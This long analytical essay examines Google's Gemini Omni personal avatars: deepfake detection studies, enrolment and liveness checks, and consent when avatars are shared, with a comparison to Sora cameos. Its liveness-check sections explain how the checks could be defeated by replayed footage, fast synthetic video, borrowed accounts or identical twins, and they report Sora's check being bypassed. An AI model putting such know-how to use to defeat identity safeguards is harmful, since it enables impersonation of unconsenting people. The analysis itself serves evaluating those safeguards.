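Guessing would give 50%, so the volunteers did have some ability, but not enough to help them much in practice. If 100 of the 1,000 clips in someone's feed were fake, a viewer with these rates would correctly suspect 53 fakes, miss the other 47, and wrongly suspect 216 real clips. About four out of five of the viewer's suspicions would be mistaken.

All seven models were older than Omni. They included Google's Veo 3.1, and the volunteers caught 47.5% of its clips. They would presumably catch fewer of Omni's if it is more realistic than Veo, as Google intends, but a high leaderboard rating wouldn't guarantee that realism. Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest public rating of the seven, yet the volunteers caught 76.5% of its clips, the largest share for any model. Voters may favor striking clips, which can also look artificial.

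With the three open models, the researchers made some clips from a text description alone and others from the first frame of a real video. Across the three models, the volunteers caught 47% of the clips made from text and 35% of those that started from a real frame, although with HunyuanVideo 1.5 they caught slightly more of the clips that started from a real frame. For LTX 2.3, they caught 25.2% of the clips that started from a real frame, almost exactly the rate at which they doubted genuine footage, so they effectively couldn't tell these clips from real ones.

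An avatar clip probably falls between these cases. Google has recordings of the person, so the model doesn't have to invent a face, but it usually has to invent the room, clothes and movement.

People scored higher in other recent experiments. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people each judged 20 clips, half of them AI-generated or AI-altered, and were right 75.3% of the time. They found obvious changes of style easy to spot, but had more trouble with subtle alterations to part of a picture and with clips from Google's Veo 2, whose motion was more coherent. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people made 780 judgments. They were right 76% of the time overall and 72% of the time on deepfakes.

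Differences between the fakes probably explain more of the gap between 64% and 76% than differences between the viewers. Shykula and colleagues also showed the same volunteers clips from two collections made mainly with older techniques, such as swapping one face for another. The volunteers caught 74.5% of the fakes in one collection and 69.8% in the other, and they recognised real clips about equally well in every collection. A score from a face-swap study is therefore weak evidence of how well people can spot fakes from a model that generates the entire picture.

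*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* also measured participants' confidence. They misjudged deepfakes more often than real videos but were, on average, almost equally confident about both (3.56 for deepfakes and 3.57 for real videos), so viewers can't rely on doubt to warn them that a clip has fooled them.

### Cloned voices

An avatar also has to sound like its owner. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested separately whether cloned voices resemble the speaker and whether they sound real. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using only two short recordings of each speaker, about as much material as an avatar owner supplies.

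In a test of resemblance, 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. They were not told that AI was involved. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one speaker. It was 11% for two different people whose voices a computer had matched for similarity, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything.

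The cloned voices could pass as a particular person's, but they were less convincing as real recordings. Another 300 listeners heard single recordings and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

Listeners judged longer recordings more accurately. The recordings averaged a little over five seconds, so a ten-second avatar clip full of speech gives people about twice as much speech to judge. But the picture may distract them, and the service that Barrington and colleagues tested is now well over a year old.

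The table compares the main results. "Average" is the mean of the two success rates where the researchers reported both, so that 50% always means guessing.

| Test | Material | People | Fakes recognised | Real ones recognised | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kramer and colleagues | Still faces from ChatGPT | 110 | 20% | 62% | 41% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent talking clips, seven models | about 118 | 53% | 76% | 64% |
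| Barrington and colleagues | Voices from ElevenLabs | 300 | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| *FakeParts* | Partly or fully generated clips | 80 | not separate | not separate | 75% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 195 | 72% | 79% | 76% |

Participants in all of these tests were looking or listening for fakes, and in most of the tests half the material was fake. People scrolling through a friend's posts aren't checking for fakes, so they would probably catch fewer of them.

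### People the viewer knows

Friends, relatives and colleagues are the viewers who matter most to an avatar owner, and it isn't obvious whether knowing someone makes a fake easier or harder to spot. Kramer and colleagues give reasons for both possibilities. Earlier research shows that people notice even small changes to a familiar face, so a friend might see that the eyes are a little too far apart. But people are also used to seeing a familiar face tired, badly lit or ten years younger, so they may attribute a slight error to the lighting.

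Familiarity with a famous face doesn't seem to help people much in spotting a fake. In their second experiment, Kramer and colleagues had ChatGPT make pictures of internationally known celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, for 115 new participants. The title of their paper describes the fakes as indistinguishable from real photographs.

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people 104 silent video clips each, averaging about 13 seconds, and asked whether the speaker was a particular named person, such as Barack Obama. The clips showed either celebrities or unknown actors whom participants had met only through a short introductory video. Participants accepted 31.9% of the fakes of celebrities but only 20.4% of the fakes of the unknown actors.

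Arisoy and colleagues conclude that familiarity offered no protection. Their figures for genuine clips point to a milder conclusion. Participants accepted 90.4% of the real clips of celebrities and 71.8% of the real clips of the unknown actors, so they were more willing to say yes to a famous face whether it was real or not. What matters is how much more often they accepted real clips than fake ones:

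- For celebrities, the gap was 90.4 − 31.9 = 58.5 percentage points.
- For the unknown actors, it was 71.8 − 20.4 = 51.4 points.

By this measure, participants told real from fake slightly better when they knew the face. There were only 24 participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the fakes were face swaps from an old research collection, which are much cruder than what Omni makes.

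The same experiment included genuine videos of celebrity lookalikes, which participants judged correctly 95% of the time. Unlike a lookalike, a face swap has the celebrity's own features, so it gets past a viewer who checks only whether the face belongs to the right person. An avatar built from someone's own recordings has the same advantage.

People can spot fakes considerably better when the speaker is familiar and the clip has sound. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study by Groh and colleagues in which participants told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time. Most people had often heard these politicians speak, and what a politician says is also a clue to whether the speech is real. An employee who gets an avatar message from their manager has the same kind of clue if the message doesn't sound like something the manager would say.

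Celebrities are poor stand-ins for friends because most people know someone like Tom Cruise only from edited films and posed photographs. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which reports experiments with unfamiliar speakers, notes that a voice clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to a partner or close friend, who has detailed and robust memories of the real voice. The idea is plausible, but the paper does not test it. To test it for avatars, researchers would have to recruit pairs of friends or spouses, make avatars of one member of each pair, and show the other a mix of avatar clips and real recordings in believable settings. Johnson's pasta clip is a test of this kind, but with only one couple, one clip and no real recording for comparison.

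Sharma's distinction between acquaintances and people who know her very well is therefore a reasonable guess. Based on the experiments with strangers, many acquaintances would probably not notice that a well-chosen clip was fake. The evidence for close family is still mostly anecdotal.

### Seeing yourself do what you never did

Several reviewers disliked seeing their own avatar clips, even though they had requested them and knew they were fake. Sharma found the resemblance "unsettling", Maring called the feature a bit creepy, and Johnson wrote that her clips made her feel weird.

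In 2021, Weisman and Peña turned photographs into talking heads that presented themselves as an AI system. Participants who saw their own face found the head more uncanny than those who saw a stranger's, and trusted the AI less as a result. In 2023, Lee and colleagues interviewed 20 people about imagined AI clones of themselves. They named one common reaction "doppelganger-phobia", the fear that a clone could exploit or displace the person it copies. Both studies concern clones that appear to act on their own. An avatar that moves only when prompted may be less disturbing, as long as its owner is the one writing the prompts.

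Seeing oneself can also be useful. In video self-modelling, a teaching method decades older than deepfakes, learners watch footage of themselves edited to show only their successful attempts. In 2007, Bellini and Akullian pooled 23 small studies of children and teenagers with autism and found that roughly 80% of scores during treatment beat the child's best score before it. The share was about as high when the children watched somebody else perform the skill, so it isn't clear how much the child's own face adds.

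Two experiments with artificial doubles are more encouraging. In 2009, Fox and Bailenson at Stanford University used virtual reality headsets to show some participants a figure with their own face running on a treadmill. These participants reported exercising more over the next 24 hours than those who had watched a stranger run or their own double stand around. The figures were simple 3D models, far less realistic than an Omni clip, and the exercise was self-reported.

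*FakeForward* (Clarke et al., 2023) used deepfakes to put the learner's face on videos of people who were good at a physical exercise or at public speaking. After watching, learners quickly improved at the exercises and felt more confident and competent as speakers. An avatar owner could try something similar by asking for a clip of themselves giving a calm, fluent talk.

In *FakeForward*, the body in the video belonged to a real person with good technique. Omni has to generate the movement, which is one of its weak points, so a learner who copies an avatar's squat may be copying poor technique. Public speaking is a safer use than sport, because a slightly wrong gesture does no harm.

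A more serious concern is that people may come to remember an event that never happened. The main study of this effect with AI-made material is *Synthetic Human Memories*, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues released in 2024. They showed 200 people photographs, gave them an unrelated task, and then showed each group of 50 a different version: the originals, AI-edited versions, AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited versions. They then asked what had been in the first photographs.

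People who had watched videos made from edited pictures reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who had seen the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. The increase in false memories is large, but the memories concerned details of pictures that the participants had seen shortly before. The pictures didn't show the participants themselves, and misremembering such details is very different from falsely believing that you have been to Paris.

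Doctored pictures of people can help give them false memories. In 2002 Wade and colleagues got childhood photographs of 20 adults from their families and pasted each one into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride that never happened. Over three interviews, half of the participants came to remember at least part of the ride. The interviewers contributed to this by treating the ride as real and repeatedly encouraging people to think about it. Garry and Wade later found that a short written story about the ride produced more false memories than the picture.

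In 2023, Murphy and colleagues showed 436 people deepfake clips from invented film remakes, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith in the lead role. On average, 49% falsely remembered a given remake, but text descriptions produced false memories just as often. The video may therefore matter less than the suggestion that the event took place.

All these participants had been misled about what they saw, whereas an avatar owner typed the prompt and knows the video is fake. Clark and colleagues published the most relevant experiment for that situation in 2012. Participants copied simple actions on camera and later watched doctored recordings in which they also appeared to perform actions they had never done. Many came to remember those actions. After the researchers told them exactly which actions were fake, participants largely stopped believing they had performed them, but some of the memory-like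 impressions remained.

Knowing that a video is false protects a person's beliefs better than it protects their memories. Avatar owners know from the start, which should make them safer than people who learn the truth afterwards. That protection could weaken if they forget where a clip came from. After five years, an owner might mistake a ten-second video of a birthday on a beach, saved among real holiday videos, for a real one. Omni has only been available since May, so nobody has yet been able to test this over such a long period.

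## What enrolment proves about the person recorded

Avatar owners know their clips are fake because they typed the prompts, but the person in a clip may not be the owner. Google relies on enrolment to ensure that they are the same person. Enrolment is fairly good evidence that somebody was in front of the phone, much weaker evidence of who they were, and very weak evidence that they took part willingly. It is also only one of several ways to put a real person into an Omni video.

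### From sign-in to a stored avatar

The user starts on a computer, signed in to a Google Account. They choose the avatar option in Gemini, or open the settings in Flow, and scan a QR code with a phone or tablet, which links the recording to their account. They then give access to the camera and microphone, record their face and voice, and return to the computer to finish. If they don't like the result, they can choose "Retake" straight away or, according to Google, at any later time.

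While recording, the user holds the phone at eye level, reads numbers aloud and turns their head when prompted, returning to the centre after each turn. Google accepts ordinary glasses but not sunglasses, masks or hats. There must be no other people, pictures of faces or other voices in the background. These rules give the model clear footage of one person. They also help with security, because a recording with two faces would leave some doubt about whose avatar the user was making.

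Google may also have human reviewers look at the recording to help "verify that you're a real person giving Google permission". It doesn't disclose how many recordings they check or whether they do so before the avatar can be used. People who tested the feature at launch had finished clips soon after recording themselves for a few minutes, so a person probably doesn't check every recording first.

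YouTube enrols users separately for its own avatars, through a "live selfie" capture. The instructions are nearly the same as Gemini's, but the user must also own an existing channel.

### Why the user has to follow prompts

The user reads numbers aloud and turns their head partly because the model needs a voice sample and side views. Google also presents these steps as a safeguard. In eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026), Nicole Brichtova, a director of product management at Google DeepMind, pointed to the number-reading step in response to concerns about deepfakes.

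The prompts can serve as a liveness check, a test that a live person is in front of the camera and not a photo, a replayed video or a synthetic one. Many people have hours of footage of themselves online, which an impostor could play to the software if it only checked for a moving face and a voice. A prompt makes this harder by requiring something that old footage is unlikely to contain.

Suppose the user has to read six digits chosen at random. There are 10⁶ possible sequences, so a particular sequence in an older recording has one chance in a million of being the right one. Three head turns, each randomly to the left or right, multiply the possibilities by 2³:

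1,000,000 × 8 = 8,000,000

These odds depend on the prompts being unpredictable, and Google doesn't say whether each user gets different numbers. If everyone read the same ones, the prompts would offer much less protection against replay.

Random prompts offer less protection against fakes produced in response to them. Omni takes minutes to make a clip, so a short time limit would rule it out. But Google's Live Avatar generates a talking face in nearly real time, so a time limit won't stop every system. Designers of liveness checks therefore also check other evidence, such as whether light falls on the face as it would on a solid object and whether the video came from the phone's camera. Google hasn't disclosed whether it uses either.

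### Live, the owner, an adult, and willing

The numbers and head turns in enrolment are direct evidence only that a live person was present. Concluding that the account's adult owner agreed to have an avatar also requires evidence that this person owns the account, is an adult and agreed freely.

Google requires the account owner to make the recording, but the evidence of ownership is the sign-in, which shows that somebody had access to the account. Google can't tell from a face alone who owns an account without a trustworthy picture of the owner for comparison. It also promises not to use the recordings to identify anyone. Read narrowly, that promise rules out searching a database for a matching face but might allow a comparison with the account's previous recording. A first enrolment has no previous recording, so Google accepts the face of whoever records first as the owner's, which security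 engineers call "trust on first use".

Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* that Google restricted personal avatars to the account holder's likeness to prevent misuse. McNeal reported the same restriction in November. Neither explained how Google enforces it.

Google has the date of birth that the user entered for the account, and in 2025 it also began estimating some users' ages from activity such as searches. Both the date and the estimate describe the account's usual user, who may not be the person on camera. The paid plan that Google originally required was also weak evidence of adulthood, since children are less likely to have a payment card.

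Software can also estimate age from a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six such programs in 2024, and on visa photographs the best was wrong by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to stop most eight-year-olds but not to tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. Google doesn't say that it estimates age from avatar recordings.

The hardest thing to show is that the person agreed freely. Completing the steps shows that they cooperated. Before Microsoft's personal voice service clones a voice, the speaker must record a statement giving their name and acknowledging that a company will make a synthetic version of their voice. This is better evidence that the speaker knew what the recording was for than a string of digits would be. But even a perfect statement can't rule out that someone off camera was threatening the speaker.

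The claims come apart in the four cases below. In each one, a live person follows every prompt.

| Person recorded | Live? | Owns the account? | Adult? | Agrees freely? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A woman whose partner forces her to enrol on her own account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A woman who enrols on her housemate's account | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A boy of 15 who enrols on his mother's account | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
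| A man who enrols on his identical twin's account | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Better liveness software would not help the coerced woman, because the recording is live. A human reviewer would probably see an adult calmly reading numbers. If her partner also controls her account, he can make videos of her whenever he likes. She could delete the recording, but only if she can get into the account without him.

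A woman might borrow her housemate's account just to make one funny clip, but her avatar stays in his account after she leaves, and "@me" in his prompts now produces her. Google's rules forbid this, but to detect it, Google would need to know what the housemate looks like.

In the boy's case, everything Google knows about the account suggests that the user is an adult. Google's instructions include "Do not allow minors to record themselves", so it probably foresaw children using a parent's account. A reviewer might notice a child of eight, but a boy of 15 could pass for 18.

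The twin would probably pass even if Google did compare his face with a picture of his brother. NIST reported in 2022 that face-recognition programs generally accept identical twins as the same person. The problem is harder if he follows the rules and enrols on his own account, because all four claims are then true, but many viewers will take the figure in his clips for his brother, who hasn't agreed to anything. Enrolment can at best establish one person's consent, even when two people share a recognisable face.

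### How often liveness checks fail

A liveness check can make two kinds of mistake. The international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines a rate for each:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that the check accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the check rejects as attacks.

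Most checks score each recording and accept those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the share of attacks accepted (APCER) but raises the share of genuine recordings refused (BPCER). A vendor who quotes only one of these rates tells customers very little, because even a check that refused everybody would have an APCER of 0%.

Take an invented example of 1,000,000 enrolments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The check accepts 5% of attacks and rejects 2% of genuine users:

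Impostors who pass: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

Honest users refused: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980

The check stops 950 of the 1,000 impostors, which lowers their share from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 19,600 accepted users. But it also refuses 21 honest users for every impostor it stops, so more than 95% of the refused recordings that human reviewers would see come from honest people.

Most services let refused users try again. If attempts were independent, allowing a second try would reduce the number of honest users refused to 999,000 × 0.02², or about 400, but raise the number of impostors accepted to 1,000 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 98. With ten tries, 40% of impostors would pass. Attempts are not independent, because an honest user with a poor camera may fail every time, and so may a crude fake. Still, a limit on the number of attempts can matter as much as the error rate for a single attempt.

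An average over all attacks can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 impostors hold up a photograph and 100 use a more sophisticated method. A check that stops every photograph but only half of the other attacks accepts only 5% of the impostors. The standard therefore requires testers to calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack.

In a public test in 2023, NIST measured how well 82 programs from 45 developers detected nine types of attack, including photographs held up to the camera and lifelike masks. Some programs detected two or three types well, but none detected all nine. Combining programs improved the results. The test covered software that judges ordinary images without prompting the user, so its results don't apply directly to an enrolment with numbers and head turns. The US Department of Homeland Security also tested products that do prompt the user,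 in a programme that began in 2023, and found large differences between them. Both sets of tests are older than Omni and provide little evidence of how well checks detect the synthetic video that people can make now.

Google gives no error rates for its avatars in its help pages or in Google DeepMind's May model card, and it names no outside test of the enrolment. It does set a limit for phone makers, whose face unlock qualifies for Android's strongest security class only if no more than 7% of attempts to fool it succeed. Without a comparable figure for avatars, outsiders can't replace the invented 5% and 2% with real numbers.

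Even those numbers would cover only part of the problem. A liveness check that made no errors would accept every person in the table above. If another 1,000 people in the example had enrolled on somebody else's account, in person and with their own faces, a check working as designed would pass all of them.

### People who never enrolled

Gemini users can also put a real person into a video by attaching a picture to a prompt. Flow accepts uploaded images and video as "ingredients", which Google explains separately from the "@me" avatar.

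For these uploads, Google relies on its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which tells users to get permission before using other people's faces or voices in Gemini, and to upload, generate and edit only material for which they have the "rights and permissions". These are separate requirements. A wedding photographer may own the copyright in a picture of a guest without having the guest's permission to use it in an AI video. The notice describes no step at which the guest confirms anything, so the user who wants the video also decides whether permission exists.

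Google also blocks some requests because they might depict prominent people. This filter can be overcautious. Users have complained that it blocked fictional characters they had created, and one reported that it mistook the user's own likeness for a prominent person's. It may protect a film star, but it isn't designed to protect a former colleague whom the public wouldn't recognise.

Creating a personal avatar requires the guided recording, so Lifehacker was right that a selfie is not enough. Johnson of The Verge needed only a selfie video to get her clips because she was editing an uploaded video, which Omni could do without a stored avatar.

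Google also uses the word "selfie" for the guided recording, which adds to the confusion. In November, Google advertised Vids avatars made from "a selfie and voice recording", which sounds like one photo and a short sound file. But in McNeal's account of the same release, the user scans a QR code, as in ordinary enrolment.

The main advantage of enrolling over uploading pictures is a cloned voice. *UGC & Creator Ads*, from invideo, which sells AI video tools, recommends two still pictures of a real person as enough for a consistent appearance in Omni video, but warns that this method doesn't include the person's cloned voice. A vendor's advice is weak evidence of quality, but Google also described avatars at launch as the only way to make Omni videos with one's own voice. An avatar is also stored, so the owner can call it up by name without finding a suitable picture each time.

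Enrolment is therefore less of an obstacle to misuse than you would expect from its error rates alone. Someone who has a photograph of a neighbour and wants a silent clip of them has little reason to attack the liveness check. The check matters most when the impostor also wants the neighbour's voice.

### Changing what someone says

Speech editing would remove much of that remaining protection, because the user could change the words in a video of anyone who has been filmed. To make the new words sound right, the model would have to imitate the speaker's voice from the footage, without enrolment.

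Google withheld speech editing from the public at launch, although the model could already do it. Google DeepMind wrote in the May card that the restriction was "for now", while it worked out how to release the feature safely.

It is unclear whether the restriction still holds, because the wording dates from May and Google DeepMind has published newer cards since. The developer version of Omni 1.1 doesn't accept audio input, so a developer couldn't supply a new voice track. This is only a hint that Google was still being cautious about speech, since a user could in principle ask for different words in a text prompt.

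The restriction never covered pictures, as Johnson's spaghetti clip shows, and Mehta notes that Vids can now change how people in a video look. A user could therefore make a colleague appear to drink alcohol at her desk, which might damage her reputation even without invented speech. The restriction also does not bind other companies, so a determined user could add speech with a voice-cloning service such as ElevenLabs.

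### Avatars from a single photo in Vids

In Vids, Google also offers a photo-based custom avatar, announced on 2 November, as an alternative to enrolment. According to Mehta, one advantage over an enrolled avatar is that users can upload several photos to get different looks. But they have to choose one of Google's existing voices.

HelenTech, a Japanese technology site, had the option to create a custom avatar from an uploaded image working on its own account, and describes it in *Google Vids、アップロードした画像からカスタムアバターを作成可能に*. The user can choose a picture from their computer, Google Drive or Google Photos. Google recommends a bright, landscape-format image with a clearly visible face and a plain background, and the user can tidy the background and correct the lighting afterwards.

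That advice is about picture quality. Neither Mehta nor HelenTech mentions any check that the photo shows the account holder or that the person in it has agreed, and most people's photo libraries include many pictures of friends and relatives. McNeal's November article lists both the custom avatar and the QR-code recording, and says an avatar is tied to the account holder's likeness. Google could plausibly apply that limit to the recording, where it has a live face to examine, but it hasn't explained how it would apply it to an uploaded photo.

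The option also made an older assurance out of date. In April, when Vids had only preset presenters, Google told users that its AI avatars "are not real people". That was reasonable for stock characters, but a Vids presenter may now be modelled on a real person. People who know the person in the photo may recognise from the stock voice that the presenter is an avatar. A new customer or job applicant who has never heard that person speak wouldn't notice that the voice is different.

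A photo-based avatar is also less closely tied to one person's account. HelenTech reports that Vids saves it in the video project, and that copying the project copies the avatar too. A colleague who receives a copy can presumably make the avatar say something new, though HelenTech doesn't describe trying this.

Administrators can switch off personal avatars in Vids, but HelenTech reports that the photo option has no such setting. A company could therefore stop its staff from making avatars through the guided recording, but not from making one from a colleague's photograph.

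## What the owner agrees to, and what changes when an avatar is shared

Suppose enrolment works as Google intends, and the person in front of the phone is the account's adult owner, taking part freely. That still leaves open how much the owner has agreed to. They could agree to any of these:

- being recorded
- being cloned, so that Google's models can show them doing things they never did
- a particular clip, with its scene and its words
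- the publication of that clip to a particular audience

Agreeing to be recorded doesn't imply agreeing to be cloned, to appear in a particular clip, or to have that clip posted. An actor who reads an audiobook agrees to a recording, but a publisher that wanted to clone her voice for the sequel would have to ask again. Someone who enrols to see themselves singing with an orchestra has agreed to a clone, but hardly to a clip in which they insult their sister. They might find that clip funny and still object to anyone posting it.

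In philosophy, the scope of a person's consent is the range of actions they permit. Tom Dougherty argues in *The Scope of Consent* (2021) that this range depends on the evidence for how to interpret what the person said or did. By that standard, an owner permits rather little just by recording the session, because they could read the numbers aloud while expecting almost any kind of clip.

People may also not know what they are agreeing to. Rogers warns users to think about what they wear during enrolment, since the outfit will probably appear in their clips. Later uses of the avatar can be a bigger surprise. Someone who enrolled in June had seen what Omni could do then, but a month later the same avatar worked in Google's image generator, and Google can presumably use it with future models that are much more convincing.

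As long as only the owner uses the avatar, their prompts show fairly clearly which clips they want, though they leave many details unspecified. In a demonstration for Wired, Elias Roman of Google Labs made a clip of himself teasing his team in front of a dumpster fire, then asked for another background and a different colour of shirt. Owners see each version first and can discard it, so a bad clip does little harm, and in practice they agree to a clip when they decide to keep it.

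### The argument from consent

Roman said the feature is for creators who want to appear in their own videos but "don't want to have to shoot themselves", Wired reported in *Google Makes It Easy to Deepfake Yourself*. That could include people who freeze on camera or have no quiet room to film in. Google makes a similar pitch to businesses, with this promise for employees: "scale your presence without the studio time".

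Nicole Brichtova of Google DeepMind described the safety problem to Rogers as preventing harm without blocking benign uses. Those aims conflict when a harmful request and a harmless one look alike. A filter that refused every prompt in which someone admits to a theft would block some fake confessions, but also a comedian's sketch about an inept burglar.

Neither of them set out a formal argument, but Google's original design fits one with three premises:

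- Google's tools clone only willing people.
- Those people's agreement covers the clips that are made of them.
- The clips wrong nobody else.

It would follow that the clips wrong nobody. The person in a clip agreed, and the last premise rules out wrongs to anyone else. The argument also relies on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that no wrong is done to a willing person.

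The argument is about wronging people, which is different from harming them. If a job applicant posts a tacky avatar clip and a recruiter rejects her for it, the clip has harmed her, but nobody has wronged her by making it. Some owners will regret their clips, which is a reason to warn them but doesn't refute the argument.

#### Are only willing people cloned?

Enrolment can't guarantee that the person recorded is the account holder or agrees freely, as the cases of the coerced partner and the borrowed account showed. People can also get around enrolment. Johnson made her spaghetti clip from an uploaded selfie video, and according to Mehta, Vids can make a custom avatar from a photo.

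Neither of these methods uses a personal avatar, so the premise holds if "cloned" means "enrolled". But then the argument applies only to the avatar feature, not to Google's video tools as a whole, and it doesn't cover someone whose colleague has uploaded a photo of them.

Another objection is that willingness requires some understanding, and Rogers set up his avatar in about five minutes, which may not be enough time to think through what could happen to it. Owners can delete the avatar later, and a decision that is easy to reverse needs less thought. This answers the objection fairly well if the owner has never used the avatar, but less well once clips exist. Google says that deleting an avatar doesn't delete videos the owner has already made and published with it.

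#### Does their agreement cover what is made?

Adrienne de Ruiter argued in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) that the distinctive wrong of deepfakes is showing people in ways they would be unwilling to be shown. On this view, agreeing to a clone does little to justify the clips made with it, because each clip has to be acceptable to the person in it.

An unshared avatar usually passes this test, since the person in the clip also asked for it. It can fail if someone else gets into the account. The owner may also come to hate a clip they once liked, such as one they made at 19 and find again at 35. But people have always had that problem with ordinary videos, and it would be odd to say that someone wronged their older self by making a silly one.

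#### Is nobody else wronged?

This is the weakest premise for an unshared avatar. A man could make a clip of himself at home, chatting about that evening's football, and send it to his wife to hide where he really was. He would have enrolled willingly and chosen every word of the prompt, but he would still have wronged her. An owner could also have their avatar accuse a colleague of stealing, without the colleague having agreed to anything.

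A wife who distrusts a text message might believe a video, because until recently faking one took a lot of skill. So a defender would be only partly right to say that the wrong lies in the deception or the slander, and that the man could have lied by text. The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2020 that recordings serve as a backstop for what people tell each other. They can correct false testimony, and people speak more carefully when a recording might expose them, but convincing fakes weaken both effects.

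A billion avatar clips might damage public trust in video, but it is hard to blame any single owner, because one clip of a user surfing in denim does no measurable damage. Labeling a video as AI-made removes much of the deception, at least when the label stays on the video.

The argument works for most of what people are likely to make with their own avatars, such as jokes, birthday greetings, and presentations whose audience knows they are synthetic. It doesn't justify clips that deceive or defame, even if the owner is willing.

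### From self-only use to sharing

Wired had called Google's self-only rule an "initial focus". In July, Android Authority found hints of sharing, including this message in the app's code: "When someone shares their ginger with you, it will appear here." "Ginger" was evidently a placeholder for "avatar", since the text's labels referred to shared avatars. The site wondered what limits Google would set on using someone else's avatar.

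Google announced avatar sharing at the end of October. 石井 (2026), in *新機能11個！2026年10月版「Gemini Drops」*, lists it as one of eleven additions in Google's monthly round-up of Gemini features, and one of four not yet available in Japanese.

To share an avatar, the owner invites a recipient by their Gmail address. The recipient must accept before they can use it. The owner can set an expiry date for the permission and can remove the recipient at any time. Removal stops the recipient from making new clips but does not delete earlier ones.

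These steps protect the owner to different degrees. Owners invite people by address, so they have to choose each recipient and can't open their avatar to the whole internet by changing one setting. Requiring the recipient to accept does little for the owner, who already agreed by sending the invitation. It mainly keeps an acquaintance's face from appearing in someone's app without their agreement. An expiry date helps because it ends the permission even if the owner forgets about it.

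Sharing also changes who makes the decisions:

| Decision | Avatar used only by its owner | Shared avatar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to record the face and voice | Owner | Owner |
| Whether to create a clone | Owner | Owner |
| What happens in a clip | Owner | Recipient |
| Whether to keep the clip | Owner | Recipient |
| Who sees it | Owner | Recipient |

The owner of a shared avatar therefore gives permission in advance for clips that nobody has thought of yet. Someone who lends a friend their car also doesn't approve each trip, but both understand that the friend can't use it for a robbery. Friends who share avatars rely on a similar understanding, but they have had only since October to develop one. A friend who would never use the car for a robbery may believe in good faith that the avatar feature is meant for clips like one of the owner robbing a bank.

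Group clips, in which a user tags several people in one prompt, complicate this further. Suppose Ben has eight friends who have each shared an avatar with him. He can pair them in

(8 × 7) / 2 = 28 ways.

Each of the eight friends agreed to let Ben use their avatar, but not necessarily to appear with any of the others. Two of them may be former partners, or may never have met. This hardly matters for a clip of the whole group at a barbecue, but separate permission from each friend isn't enough for a clip of two of them kissing.

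### Can the owner see, approve or delete a recipient's clips?

It is unclear whether Google gives owners any of these powers. Earlier clips remain after the owner removes the recipient, so withdrawing permission evidently doesn't delete them. There could be a separate way to delete or report a clip.

Seeing, approving and deleting a recipient's clips protect the owner at different stages. An owner who can see the clips can complain about them and remove the recipient, but only after the clips exist. Approval would stop unwanted clips from leaving the app, and would come closest to giving the owner the control they have over an unshared avatar. Deletion limits the damage afterwards, but only inside Google's services. If the recipient has downloaded a clip and sent it to a group chat, deleting it in Gemini won't remove the copies on other people's phones.

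Giving owners all three would have drawbacks. If owners could see every draft, recipients could no longer try out an idea and discard it privately. Requiring approval for each clip would make casual jokes tedious, and an owner with ten keen friends might start approving everything without looking. If owners could delete any clip they appear in, one of five friends in a holiday video could erase it for everybody after falling out with the rest.

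A reasonable compromise would be to let recipients make drafts privately but require the owner's approval before they download or post one. The owner would review only the clips a recipient wanted to keep, and would approve the finished video rather than a prompt that could produce many different ones. A recipient could still film the screen with another phone, but they would know they were evading the owner's decision.

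### What happened with cameos in OpenAI's Sora app

OpenAI had already tried sharing avatars on a large scale. Its Sora app, released on 30 September 2025, was a social network for AI video. Users recorded their face and voice much as they do in Gemini, and OpenAI called the result a cameo. After a trademark dispute with Cameo, a company that sells personal videos from celebrities, OpenAI changed the name to "characters".

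A Sora user could restrict a cameo to themselves, to people they approved, or to "mutuals" (accounts they followed that also followed them), or they could open it to everyone. A user could therefore give strangers permission with one tap, whereas the owner of a Gemini avatar has to invite each recipient.

In another respect, Sora gave owners more control than Google is known to give. OpenAI told users that they could see every video containing their cameo, including other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete any of them. They could also withdraw permission at any time. A few days after launch, OpenAI let owners add written instructions, such as to keep them out of videos with political commentary or to have their cameo wear a fedora in every clip.

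These controls did not prevent embarrassing videos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his cameo to everyone, and one of the app's best-known early clips looked like security footage of him stealing graphics cards from a shop. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for The Washington Post, gave his friends access and soon saw videos of himself burning an American flag and being arrested for drunk driving. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider reported that strangers had used her cameo to make fetish videos.

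All three had given permission, so nobody had to defeat an identity check to make the clips. Sora's check could be defeated, though. The security company Reality Defender said it had got past it within a day of launch by impersonating well-known people. Fowler and Notopoulos had each given a general permission, and people used it to make particular clips that they would have refused. Both could delete a video once they found it, but others might already have seen it.

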